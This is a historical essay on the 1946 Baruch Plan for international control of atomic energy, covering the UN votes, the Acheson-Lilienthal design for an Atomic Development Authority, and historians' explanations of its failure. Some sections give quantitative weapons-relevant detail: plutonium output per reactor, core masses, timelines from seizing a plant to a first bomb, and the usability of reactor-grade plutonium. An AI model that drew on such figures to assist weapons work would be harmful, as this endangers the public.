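# The Baruch Plan and Whether International Control of Atomic Energy Was Achievable

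## What was the Baruch Plan, and how did the talks end?

The Baruch Plan was a proposal for controlling atomic energy that the United States put to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, ten months after it had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. It takes its name from Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it. Under the plan, an international body called the Atomic Development Authority would own or control every activity in the world that could lead to a bomb. Once the system was running, the United States would give up its bombs. People at the time called such schemes "international control", meaning binding international regulation of atomic weapons and of the materials and plants needed to make them. The Soviet Union refused and offered its own plan. The talks went on without result until 1949, and in August of that year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

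### Fissile material, the monopoly and the veto

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Very few materials, called fissile, can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The two that mattered in 1946 were uranium-235 and plutonium.

Neither uranium-235 nor plutonium can be mined in a form ready for a bomb. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically, so a plant has to separate the atoms by a tiny difference in mass. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from dangerously radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, spent most of its money on enormous factories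 for these two jobs at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Designing the weapon was also hard, but a country with enough fissile material had done most of the work of building one. The American plans therefore concentrated on mines, reactors and separation plants, because anyone who controlled those would control the bomb.

From 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, a situation historians call the atomic monopoly. Its stockpile was small for most of this period. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) puts it at fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. The monopoly made the bargaining lopsided because the United States would have to surrender weapons it already held, while the Soviet Union would have to surrender an unfinished programme that it did not discuss.

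The veto applies in the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action. In the 1940s the Council had eleven members, five of them permanent (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). A decision needed seven votes, and on any matter of substance a single "no" from a permanent member defeated it. An abstention does not count as a "no", and the veto does not apply to questions of procedure, such as forwarding a document.

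The veto was a problem for atomic control because a permanent member caught secretly building bombs could use it to block its own punishment. But Moscow worried about losing the veto. Most UN members stood closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, and the veto was the Soviet Union's one sure defence against a hostile majority.

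### From Hiroshima to the vote of December 1946

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. By the end of August, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union was therefore already working on a bomb as fast as it could before anyone formally proposed international control.

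In November the American, British and Canadian governments agreed to work for control of atomic energy through a UN commission, and in December the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took the proposal to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow. The Soviet side had put the subject last on a long agenda. To Byrnes's surprise, it accepted the proposal on condition that the commission report to the Security Council and answer to it on security matters. The Department of Energy's account rightly treats this condition as significant, because it made the whole enterprise subject to the Soviet veto six months before Baruch tried to exempt part of it.

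The General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946. Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States, France, China and Canada sponsored the resolution, according to the UN record of the debate. A New Zealand parliamentary paper reports that the Soviet delegate called it the first important act of the members' joint efforts for peace, and that nobody disagreed. The commission consisted of the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada. Its task was to draft proposals for the following: the exchange of basic science, control to keep atomic energy peaceful, the removal of atomic weapons from national arsenals, and safeguards, including inspection, against cheating. It could only make recommendations.

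The United States still had to decide what it wanted. Byrnes had given that job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, on 7 January, according to Acheson's covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Another consultant, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied the physics and much of the thinking. The consultants proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on all dangerous atomic activities. They left out any mention of punishment to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Acheson sent the report to Byrnes on 17 March.

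Relations between the wartime allies had meanwhile worsened sharply in February and March 1946. The diplomat George Kennan warned Washington in his "Long Telegram" from Moscow that Soviet hostility ran deep. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date for leaving, and Winston Churchill declared at Fulton, Missouri, that an "iron curtain" had come down across Europe.

President Truman asked Baruch to lead the negotiations on the same day that Acheson handed in the report. Baruch was seventy-five, had advised presidents since the First World War, and did not want to present someone else's plan. After weeks of argument, he kept the Authority but changed some of the terms. The change that drew the most attention was a demand for guaranteed punishment of violators, with no veto to protect them. He presented the revised plan to the UNAEC on 14 June, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes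 his opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June. He proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Measures to check compliance would come later, and the veto would stay. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the United States would disarm before the Soviet Union opened itself to controls, as Moscow wanted, or only once controls were working, as Washington wanted.

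The Department of Energy's history slightly overstates the deadlock of the following six months when it describes them as a debate in name only, in which neither side showed any inclination to move. The UNAEC's scientific committee examined whether control was technically feasible and reported in October. During the autumn session of the General Assembly, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that no state should have a veto over the daily work of inspectors. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reports that Gromyko repeated this at the end of December. But the two sides still disagreed about the veto over punishment and about whether control or disarmament should come first, and a concession made in a public debate is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty.

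On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution meant to force a decision before the end of the year, when three of the twelve members would rotate off the commission. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had made known their displeasure at American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed an immediate showdown. Baruch gave some ground by accepting a Canadian amendment, which sent the text to a working committee to align its wording with a disarmament resolution the Assembly had just passed. Ten members voted for this, Poland abstained, and Gromyko announced he was not taking part.

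The commission met for the decisive vote on 30 December at Lake Success, New York. Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) listed his main objections in a cable home that evening: the draft report did not place the control system firmly under the Security Council, its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and a decision to prohibit atomic weapons ought to come first. He asked the commission to put the draft aside and go through the American proposals of 5 December item by item. The Australians answered that this meant throwing away six months of work. The Dutch delegate considered asking for a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much everyone agreed on, but decided against it.

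Ten members voted to adopt the report: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States. No member voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan, and within the commission it was. But the ten had adopted a report to the Security Council, eighty-five pages of findings and principles. It was not a treaty and obliged no government to do anything.

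### What the Security Council did

The December 1946 vote on the plan took place in the UNAEC, which decided by majority and gave no member a veto. The Security Council did not vote on the plan that year, so the many accounts that say the Soviet Union vetoed it there in 1946 are wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe also place the December vote in the Council, and add that contemporaries understood the two abstentions as an "effective veto". That was a reasonable forecast of what the Soviet Union would do if the Council ever had to approve the plan, but it is wrong as a description of what happened in 1946. The Department of Energy has the right kind of vote but misdates it to 31 December, which is the date on the report.

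| Date | Body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | UNAEC | Send the American text to a working committee | Passed 10–0; Poland abstained, Soviet Union took no part |
| 30 December 1946 | UNAEC | Adopt the first report, with Baruch's principles | Passed 10–0; Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| 10 March 1947 | Security Council | Ask the UNAEC to continue and report again | Passed unanimously |
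| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the UNAEC's findings and proposals (American draft) | 9–2; failed, because the Soviet Union voted against |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the three reports to the General Assembly (Canadian draft) | Passed 9–0; Soviet Union and Ukrainian SSR abstained |

In March 1947 the Council avoided a decision. The official text, in the UN Security Council's *Resolutions and Decisions of the Security Council 1947* (1964), treats any agreement on separate parts of the report as preliminary, since no nation could finally accept one part without accepting the whole control plan. The Council told the UNAEC to continue its work, move towards a draft treaty and deliver a second report. The vote was unanimous, and the Soviet Union could support the resolution without conceding anything.

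The second report followed in September 1947. The third, which reached the Council in May 1948, reported a deadlock and recommended that the commission suspend negotiations until the great powers and Canada could find some basis for agreement. On 11 June the United States submitted a draft resolution asking the Council to approve the commission's reports, and it went to a vote on 22 June. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records nine votes in favour and two against, from the Soviet Union and the Ukrainian SSR, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat. The resolution failed because the Soviet Union was a permanent member and its vote against was a veto. The usual story wrongly places the veto a year and a half earlier.

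The United States had expected the veto. Eleven days earlier, the State Department's telegram *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* had called a Soviet "yes" unlikely and set out how the debate should go. The first aim was to draw the world's attention to the soundness of the majority's plan and to the Soviet refusal. After a veto, a friendly delegation was to move a very short resolution that merely forwarded the reports, and the Americans were to argue that this was procedural and so not subject to the veto. Canada's General McNaughton moved such a resolution within minutes. Gromyko denied that it was procedural but abstained, saying he would not drag the Council through the complicated steps needed to contest the point.

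That afternoon the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, made the Soviet case with an analogy. Suppose, he said, that Chicago decided to stop the slaughter of cattle. The simple course would be to forbid it and enforce the ban, but the butchers would reply that the city must first control the ores used to make their knives. The comparison is flawed because city officials can check whether slaughterhouses are working, while nobody in 1948 could see inside a closed Soviet plant. Still, it shows how American insistence on controlling materials looked, or could be made to look, from the Soviet side.

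So the veto of 1948 only put on record a failure that both sides already knew about. The General Assembly voiced deep concern in November 1948 and asked the UNAEC to keep trying, but the commission became inactive after July 1949. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, years before most American intelligence officers and military planners had expected it. (Some histories, including Wu's 1972 *The Baruch Plan*, date the test to 23 September, the day Truman announced it.) The remaining talks among the great powers and Canada stopped in November 1949. Ten years later the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

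### What "achievable" can mean

People who argue about whether international control was achievable often have different claims in mind. One is that both governments would have signed an agreement. Another is that the system, once signed, would have worked, in the sense that no country could have built a bomb without the others finding out in time. The third is that the system would have survived a war scare, a change of leaders or a crisis like the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948.

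These can conflict. Stalin could easily have signed a bare promise not to make bombs, and then broken it just as easily. A strict system of ownership and inspection had a better chance of working, but its strictness made it harder to get signed. An agreement could also have worked well for several years and then collapsed, leaving reactors and separation plants to whoever seized them first. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

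All three are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if some stated event had been different. Nobody can say whether the Soviet Union "would have signed" without specifying what would have been different. For example, Truman might have picked someone other than Baruch, Roosevelt might have told Stalin about the bomb in 1944, or Stalin might have died in 1945. The answer may well differ for each change, and an answer about signing need not apply to whether the agreement would have worked or lasted.

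Historians cannot avoid counterfactual reasoning. Fearon (2011), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observes that scholars of international relations routinely test a supposed cause by imagining a case in which it is absent. Anyone who says that Baruch wrecked the talks is claiming that they would have gone better without him. The danger is that writers may imagine whatever past suits their argument. Levy, in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against such "counterfactuals of convenience" and asks writers to specify plausible alternative worlds clearly. The minimal rewrite rule, which Zhao discusses in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, is to change as little of the historical record as possible.

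Small changes to the history are more informative because they leave most of the evidence usable. If Truman had sent Acheson to the UN instead of Baruch, Stalin, his bomb programme, the Red Army in Europe and the mood of the US Congress would have been much the same, so historians can still infer a good deal from the documents of 1946 about how Stalin and Congress would have reacted. If Stalin had trusted the Americans, an agreement would have followed almost at once, but only because this assumption removes the main obstacle. The documents no longer help in that case, because a Soviet leader who trusted the Americans would have behaved differently over Poland, Iran and much else before the talks began.

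Finding that one small change would not have produced an agreement does not prove that two or three changes together would also have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They recommend putting less weight on how it ended than on how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their decisions.

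## How would the control authority have worked, and could it have prevented a secret bomb?

Whether the control system would have worked if both governments had signed is partly an engineering question, and the five consultants behind the American plan spent more than seven weeks on it. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea they had started from, which was also the one most people had in 1945, of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check that nobody made one.

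### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

Inspecting nationally owned reactors is difficult because civilian and military work look alike until near the end. A country that wants electricity from uranium has to mine it, refine it and run a reactor, which makes plutonium whether or not the country wants it. A country that wants a bomb does the same things. An inspector therefore has to work out what the reactor's owners intend to do with the plutonium, and keep watching in case they change their minds.

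The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory like the one at Oak Ridge that separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and account books, and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job. They also thought that inspectors who only inspected would fall behind the science and be unable to search intelligently for factories that used processes they didn't know about.

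The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave most weight to a political problem. As long as governments owned the plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat. Inspection would make matters worse, because every visit would be a public challenge to the host's good faith.

The consultants were probably right about the inspection available to them in 1946 but too pessimistic about inspection in general. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nationally owned plants in many countries. Olli Heinonen, its former head of inspections, writes in the foreword to Jones (2018), *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, that the agency would very probably detect the sudden removal of a significant amount of used fuel from the stocks it monitors. But its inspectors rely on measuring instruments that nobody had in 1946.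 Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, traces many of them to a Los Alamos programme that began in the mid-1960s.

### Making the activity itself illegal

Barnard and colleagues proposed that only an international body be allowed to mine uranium, even for peaceful use. An inspector who found a national mine would then have found a violation, without having to prove what the ore was for. They called the opening of such a mine a "red light", along with a nation building a plutonium reactor or interfering with one that the international body owned. They did not specify how other countries should respond, and Baruch later added guaranteed punishment.

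The Atomic Development Authority would be the owner. The consultants did not want it to own everything, so they needed a test for what it should own. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small alterations. Those problems were getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, and making the weapon. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sorts atomic activities as follows.

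| Activity | Who would run it | The consultants' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Separating uranium-235 | Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority | Concerns the weapon itself |
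| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Nations | No use in a bomb |
| Small research reactors | Nations, under licence | Too little material, and "denatured" |
| Power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Nations, under licence and supervision | Two or three years' work to turn the fuel into a few bombs |

Thorium is on the list because a reactor can turn it into bomb material, although it cannot sustain a chain reaction without uranium to start it. Controlling thorium was a precaution in case small amounts of uranium escaped control. The consultants admitted that the line between safe and dangerous would move as the science changed, and they expected the Authority to keep redrawing it.

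### What the Authority would do all day

The Authority's first job would have been to control uranium and thorium ore. It would have continuously surveyed the world's geology, owned or leased every useful deposit, run the mines and refineries, and sold by-products such as radium and vanadium. Uranium was the obvious material to control because, as far as anyone knew, every bomb and reactor needed it. The UN Atomic Energy Commission (1946) adopted a similar finding in its *First Report*, which named uranium and thorium as the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel.

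The Authority would also build and operate the large reactors and separation plants, run laboratories, and do research on bombs. The consultants reasoned that atomic weapons design was still new, and that an Authority ignorant of a new design could neither look for it nor redraw the line between safe and dangerous activities to cover it. They also hoped that creative work would attract better people than policing alone, which they feared would draw the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads.

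Much of the remaining inspection would happen during the Authority's routine licensing and advisory work. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit its design, obtain a licence and lease the fuel, and the Authority's engineers would then visit to give advice and inspect the site. If the Authority suspected activity at a place it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to allow access. The consultants planned that, once the system was running, only raw materials would be inspected on a large scale.

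### The strategic balance

In 1946 Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and other countries had only American goodwill to protect them. The consultants wanted the Authority to build similar plants in other countries until no nation had a marked advantage, which they called a strategic balance. They did not propose tearing down the American plants.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that the Authority could not hold its plants by force, since any guard it posted would be "little more than a token". If a government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would protect themselves by taking over the plants on theirs. All of them would then be about equally far from a bomb, and they would know from the seizure that the race had begun. Plants would therefore be allotted to countries on strategic grounds. The host could choose the site within its borders to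 suit its industry, and would receive the electricity at the plant.

The plan would have put plutonium reactors in the Soviet Union if Moscow had accepted it. This was deliberate, and it makes sense given the consultants' assumptions, because a country two years behind its rival has a stronger reason to cheat than one that is level. But having equal plants would not give countries equal chances in a seizure, because a government that plans one picks the day and can prepare in advance. The balance would also do nothing for countries without a plant. The United States would also have kept its experienced bomb-builders. The consultants counted on that to reassure Americans during the changeover, but it can hardly have reassured other countries.

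### How much warning would a seizure give?

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to acquire enough atomic weapons to significantly influence the outcome of a war. The size of the first Hanford reactors allows a rough check of this estimate.

Each reactor was designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this kind makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt, or about 225 grams a day at that power. The Nagasaki bomb contained roughly 6.2 kilograms, so a seized reactor would need about four weeks to make the plutonium for one bomb. *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 1993) uses a hypothetical core of seven or eight kilograms for a bomb of this type, which would take about five weeks.

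The fuel then has to cool, a chemical plant has to extract the plutonium, and metalworkers have to shape the core. For planning purposes, the IAEA allows one to three months to turn used fuel into finished metal parts, assuming the extraction plant exists and the rest of the weapon is ready. Adding the four weeks gives two to four months from seizure to first bomb.

The American record suggests that this is about right for a technically competent country. According to Mark and colleagues, the reactors that supplied the first American test started up in December 1944. The test took place about seven months later, on 16 July 1945, even though the Americans were also extracting plutonium on an industrial scale for the first time and inventing the bomb that would use it.

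The calculated two to four months does not strictly contradict the consultants' "a year or more", because they were estimating the time to a militarily important number of bombs and the calculation gives the time to one. After the first bomb, the reactor would supply another core about every four weeks, or ten to twelve bombs by the end of the first year. The entire American stockpile in 1947 was fewer than twenty. Whether ten bombs would have an "important influence" depends on the war. Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls* quotes a State Department panel of January 1953 that put the American requirement for a knockout attack on the Soviet Union "well into four figures", and ten is very few by that standard. But a government that wanted to frighten a neighbour in a crisis would need only one or two, and could have them within a few months. The consultants' estimate of a year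 is therefore fair for a long war between great powers but much too long for anything else.

Several details would change this result. A reactor that had been running for months before the seizure would already contain plutonium, and whoever seized it could remove the oldest fuel first. In a freshly loaded reactor, four weeks' output would be spread thinly through some 200 tons of uranium, and extracting it would take much longer. If the Authority had put the extraction plant in a different country from the reactor, whoever seized the reactor would have to build one. The worst case would be the seizure of plutonium that had already been extracted, since making a bomb from it would require no reactor and little of the chemistry. The IAEA estimates that making weapon parts from plutonium metal takes only seven to ten days.

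The consultants saw the danger of stockpiles. They wanted the Authority to keep them small and, as far as practicable, to denature them.

### Denaturing

The word "denature" comes from the alcohol trade, where manufacturers add something foul to industrial spirit so that nobody will drink it. Denaturing fissile material means mixing it with another isotope (a chemically identical form) of the same element. The mixture should still work in a reactor but not in a bomb, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes. Time called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report.

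For uranium the claim is largely true. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will not make a practical bomb, and making it usable again requires a separation plant. In a statement that the State Department (1946) released on 9 April, less than two weeks after publishing the report, twelve Manhattan Project scientists estimated that it would take one to three years to build such plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, they said, the delay would be only "some months". Under the strategic balance, several countries would have had separation plants, so one of the plan's safeguards weakened another. A government that seized both denatured uranium and a separation plant would have been delayed by only months.

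The claim is wrong for plutonium. Weapons need the isotope plutonium-239. The denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. According to Mark and colleagues, a gram of plutonium-240 gives off about forty thousand times as many stray neutrons as a gram of plutonium-239. In the Nagasaki design, explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough to sustain the chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the squeeze is complete, the core blows apart early and the bomb loses much of its power.

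Much, but not all. The reaction cannot begin until the core has become dense enough to sustain it, and even the earliest possible start releases a few per cent of the full energy. For a bomb like the first one, with a full power of 20 kilotons (equal to 20,000 tons of TNT), Mark and colleagues put this minimum at around half a kiloton. They also worked out the odds of doing better, for plutonium with increasing numbers of stray neutrons:

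| Stray neutrons, compared with the first test | Chance of full power | Chance of more than 5 kilotons | Chance of more than 1 kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 times as many | 28% | 54% | 82% |
| 20 times as many | 8% | 29% | 67% |
| 40 times as many | 0.6% | 8% | 45% |

If the first test used plutonium with one or two per cent of plutonium-240, then plutonium from a modern power station falls roughly between the last two rows of the table. Bomb makers using it could not predict the exact power of the explosion, but they could count on the equivalent of at least several hundred tons of TNT. Compressing the core twice as fast would noticeably improve the odds of a more powerful explosion.

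The table starts from estimates that Oppenheimer sent to Washington a week after the first test. He put the chance of a disappointing explosion at about 12 per cent and thought even a bad one should not yield much less than 1,000 tons. So Oppenheimer, who did the most to shape the report, already knew that early neutrons weaken a plutonium bomb without preventing the explosion.

The consultants relied on denaturing partly because plutonium-240 had already made one weapon design unworkable. A gun-type bomb pushes two pieces of plutonium together far more slowly than explosives can squeeze a core, so stray neutrons from plutonium-240 would almost certainly have set it off early. Los Alamos had to abandon the design in 1944. Better designs also remained untested. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes on nuclear policy, describes hollow cores and "levitated"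 cores, which have an air gap that lets the squeeze gather speed. Weapon designers had proposed both before the first test but thought them too risky for the first bombs. American tests in the late 1940s showed that they worked. Secrecy mattered too, since outside scientists could not check a claim whose basis they were not allowed to see.

The consultants conceded that new methods "not in principle impossible" to develop might alter the situation, though they considered the prospect doubtful and said it would take a major effort. The April statement, which Oppenheimer and his fellow consultant Charles Thomas signed, went further and acknowledged that in some cases denaturing would only make a weapon less effective.

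In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had exploded a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Jones (2013) notes that the government has released only a few facts about the test, including that the yield was below 20 kilotons, and that the details are much disputed. Some in the nuclear industry deny that the plutonium was reactor-grade. Whether reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a bomb does not depend on the outcome of that dispute. Jones argues in the later book that 1950s designs with a smaller core would reliably yield five kilotons. Many who reject that conclusion concede that the material will explode and say only that no sensible government would choose it, but this is not reassuring if a government has no other material.

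### What falls with denaturing

The plan's central idea was that the Authority would have ownership and any national mine or plutonium plant would be a violation. That never depended on denaturing, which meant spoiling the material for use in bombs. Tracers and small research reactors could also still be allowed without denaturing, because they hold or make too little material to matter. Time therefore exaggerated when it called denaturing the plan's "heart & soul".

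Denaturing would not have made it safe to leave power stations under national control. A reactor running on denatured plutonium would hold usable bomb material. Denatured uranium would help only briefly, because the uranium-238 that spoils the fuel for bombs turns into plutonium inside the reactor, and operators can limit the unwanted isotopes in that plutonium by removing the fuel early. The warning time that the consultants expected from denatured stockpiles would also shrink from years to a few months or less.

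The loss of denaturing was serious because the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from safe reactors in national or private hands. Without it, the Authority would have had to run nearly all atomic power, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that a complete monopoly would be "hard to live under" and might put effective internationalisation out of reach. The mistake about plutonium therefore made the plan look more acceptable than it was. A corrected version could have been about as safe, but fewer governments and companies would have wanted it.

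### Finding a hidden mine or plant in the 1940s

A government that seized the Authority's plants would be noticed, but one that built its own in secret would be harder to detect. It would need a mine, a refinery, a weapons laboratory, and either a separation plant or both a reactor and an extraction plant. The consultants thought that an effort on this scale "should be impossible to hide".

Several installations are much harder to hide than one if the chances of hiding each are independent. A cheat with a 70 per cent chance of hiding each of five installations would then have about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of hiding them all. But in a police state the chances are not independent, because a government that can keep strangers out of a whole region can hide everything in it at once. Closed states had their own reasons for keeping strangers out.

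Control of ore was supposed to be the surest check, but it was the first to fail. The consultants knew that uranium is widespread, but they believed that rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions. As Summerscales recounts, prospectors had found by the 1950s that the ore was more abundant than people had thought, and control of the mines was no longer workable. The best mine of the 1940s, Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, typically yielded ore that was 65 per cent uranium. Some 300 tons of that would fill a Hanford reactor. The same reactor would need 200,000 tons of ore containing a tenth of one per cent, but mining companies dig up far more than that for other metals, so an operation of that size would not necessarily stand out. In the 1950s South Africa began extracting uranium from the ore of its gold mines. Because gold mining is legal, the existence of such a mine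 would not reveal a violation, and inspectors would again have to ask what the owners do with the uranium.

If control of the ore failed, the authority would have had few other ways to detect a secret bomb program. Inspectors in the 1940s could survey the ground with radiation counters, check electricity and freight records, and question people, but only if the government let them in. The consultants suggested monitoring power supplies, because separation plants like those at Oak Ridge used enormous amounts of electricity. They added that such plants would probably always be huge, though no law of nature required it. The gas centrifuges that later replaced them are much smaller. There were no satellites to search for hidden plants. American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, but this revealed the bomb only after it had exploded.

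Outsiders knew little about the actual Soviet programme. It had mines in several countries and a reactor complex in the Urals, yet most American intelligence officers misjudged the date of the first test by years. The comparison is a little unfair to the consultants, whose plan would have put foreign geologists and engineers to work inside the Soviet Union. But Heinonen still calls the discovery of secret plants the "Achilles heel" of verification, despite satellites and sixty years of practice. He cites a reactor in Syria and an enrichment plant at Fordow in Iran, where the outside world depended largely on information from national intelligence services.

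### Early warning instead of prevention

Defenders of the plan can reply that the consultants never promised perfect safeguards. The consultants wrote that any system of safeguards "involves some risk", and that the question was whether the risk was so large that the world should give up on control and accept national atomic arsenals. They wanted danger signals early enough for other countries to act.

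By that standard, the slow pace of a secret programme helps. The Soviet Union had captured German scientists, stolen American designs and given the project priority in its economy, but it still needed four years from Stalin's order to the first explosion. Other countries that found the reactor in the third year would have had a year left to respond, more than a seizure would have given them. They could also have used their own plants to build bombs, so the cheat's lead over them was what mattered. With a clear warning and a quick decision, that lead might have been only a few weeks.

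I would not dismiss this.

The reply is strongest against an open seizure or a large programme to build an arsenal, and weaker against a small programme. A single hidden reactor the size of Hanford's first could have produced enough material for a bomb a month, and its owners might have stopped at ten. Because no other country would have had any bombs under the plan, those ten would have mattered more than they would in a world with thousands of warheads. Other countries might have first learned of them through an ultimatum.

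## How do historians explain the failure?

The talks broke down over the veto and the order of disarmament, rather than over uranium supplies or denatured plutonium. Historians have therefore looked for the cause in the two governments and their rivalry, and they offer four explanations. The first is that the Soviet Union would have refused any real control. The second is that American terms, and American reliance on the bomb, made a Soviet refusal certain. The third is that the situation ruled out agreement whatever the leaders wanted. The fourth is that the two governments had a real chance of agreement and missed it.

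Few historians hold only one of these views. They differ most clearly in what they think would have had to change.

### A Soviet refusal of any real control

Most American officials in the late 1940s thought the Baruch Plan failed because detecting cheating required foreign inspectors inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin would never let them in.

The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), a critical review of a book that defended Moscow, makes the case against Moscow well. The United States was offering to give up both its monopoly and its near-certainty of staying ahead for years, and the reviewer found it hard to blame Washington for wanting a few months' warning in return. In the review's account, Moscow's offers always conceded too little and came too late. Its 1946 proposals barely mentioned inspection. In 1947 it accepted inspectors, but only at plants it had declared, and they could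 not live on site. By then most of the UNAEC had decided that inspectors must be free to search the countryside for undeclared plants. In 1948 Moscow conceded that the agreements on destroying bombs and on control could be concluded together.

A more sympathetic reader could point out that the Soviet position had moved towards the American one in each of two successive years, but neither concession would have exposed a hidden plant. The reviewer could not have settled the matter without knowing what Stalin wanted, and nobody in the West could read his papers in 1948.

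The fullest early history is *The New World, 1939–1946* (1962) by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the first volume of the US Atomic Energy Commission's own history. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* refers readers to it for the details. Official accounts were not always one-sided. *The Manhattan Project*, F. G. Gosling's short history for the Department of Energy, says that Moscow would not surrender its veto. It also says that Washington would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, because Soviet troops seemed to threaten eastern Europe while American forces were rapidly demobilising.

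Oppenheimer was also reluctant to blame only the Soviets. In a January 1948 article that Summerscales quotes, he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer" but said Americans still had to ask why they had failed. He thought Washington should have dealt with Soviet leaders directly at the highest level.

This explanation holds that Stalin would have refused any plan strict enough to work, whoever offered it and whenever, so his refusal of Baruch's plan is not enough to prove it. If it is right, sending Acheson instead of Baruch would have made no difference, and only a change in Moscow could have helped. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course".

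### American terms and the "winning weapon"

Patrick Blackett, a British physicist and former naval officer, published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* in 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize. He wanted to explain why Moscow had objected to an offer that most people in the West thought generous, and the book annoyed the Spectator's reviewer.

Blackett started with bombing statistics. According to the summary of his argument in *P.M.S. Blackett* (Fowler, 1949), the Allies had dropped over a million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany without decisively breaking its morale or production. Blackett counted one atomic bomb as equal to two thousand tons of ordinary bombs, so the campaign against Germany matched about 500 atomic bombs. The United States had about fifty in 1948. If fifty could not defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, an American promise to scrap them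 was worth less than it seemed.

Blackett thought Washington asked a lot in return. Inspectors would learn where Soviet munitions factories were, which would help bombers of any kind. The Authority might hold back atomic power, which the Soviet Union needed more than the United States did. The last stage, when the Americans would dispose of their bombs, might never come. Abolishing the veto over punishment was pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war.

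The military premise is the weakest part of Blackett's argument. The Spectator's reviewer replied that if Germany had been known to have two or three atomic bombs, the Allies would probably not have dared to land in Normandy, where their supplies had to come through one small area. A system that has to stop a government from secretly building three bombs must be much stricter than one that only has to stop it from building hundreds. The reviewer largely agreed with Blackett about the veto, but noticed that Blackett had weakened his own point. Without a veto, smaller countries would be legally bound to let others use their territory as bases against the offender, so abolishing it would have had some effect.

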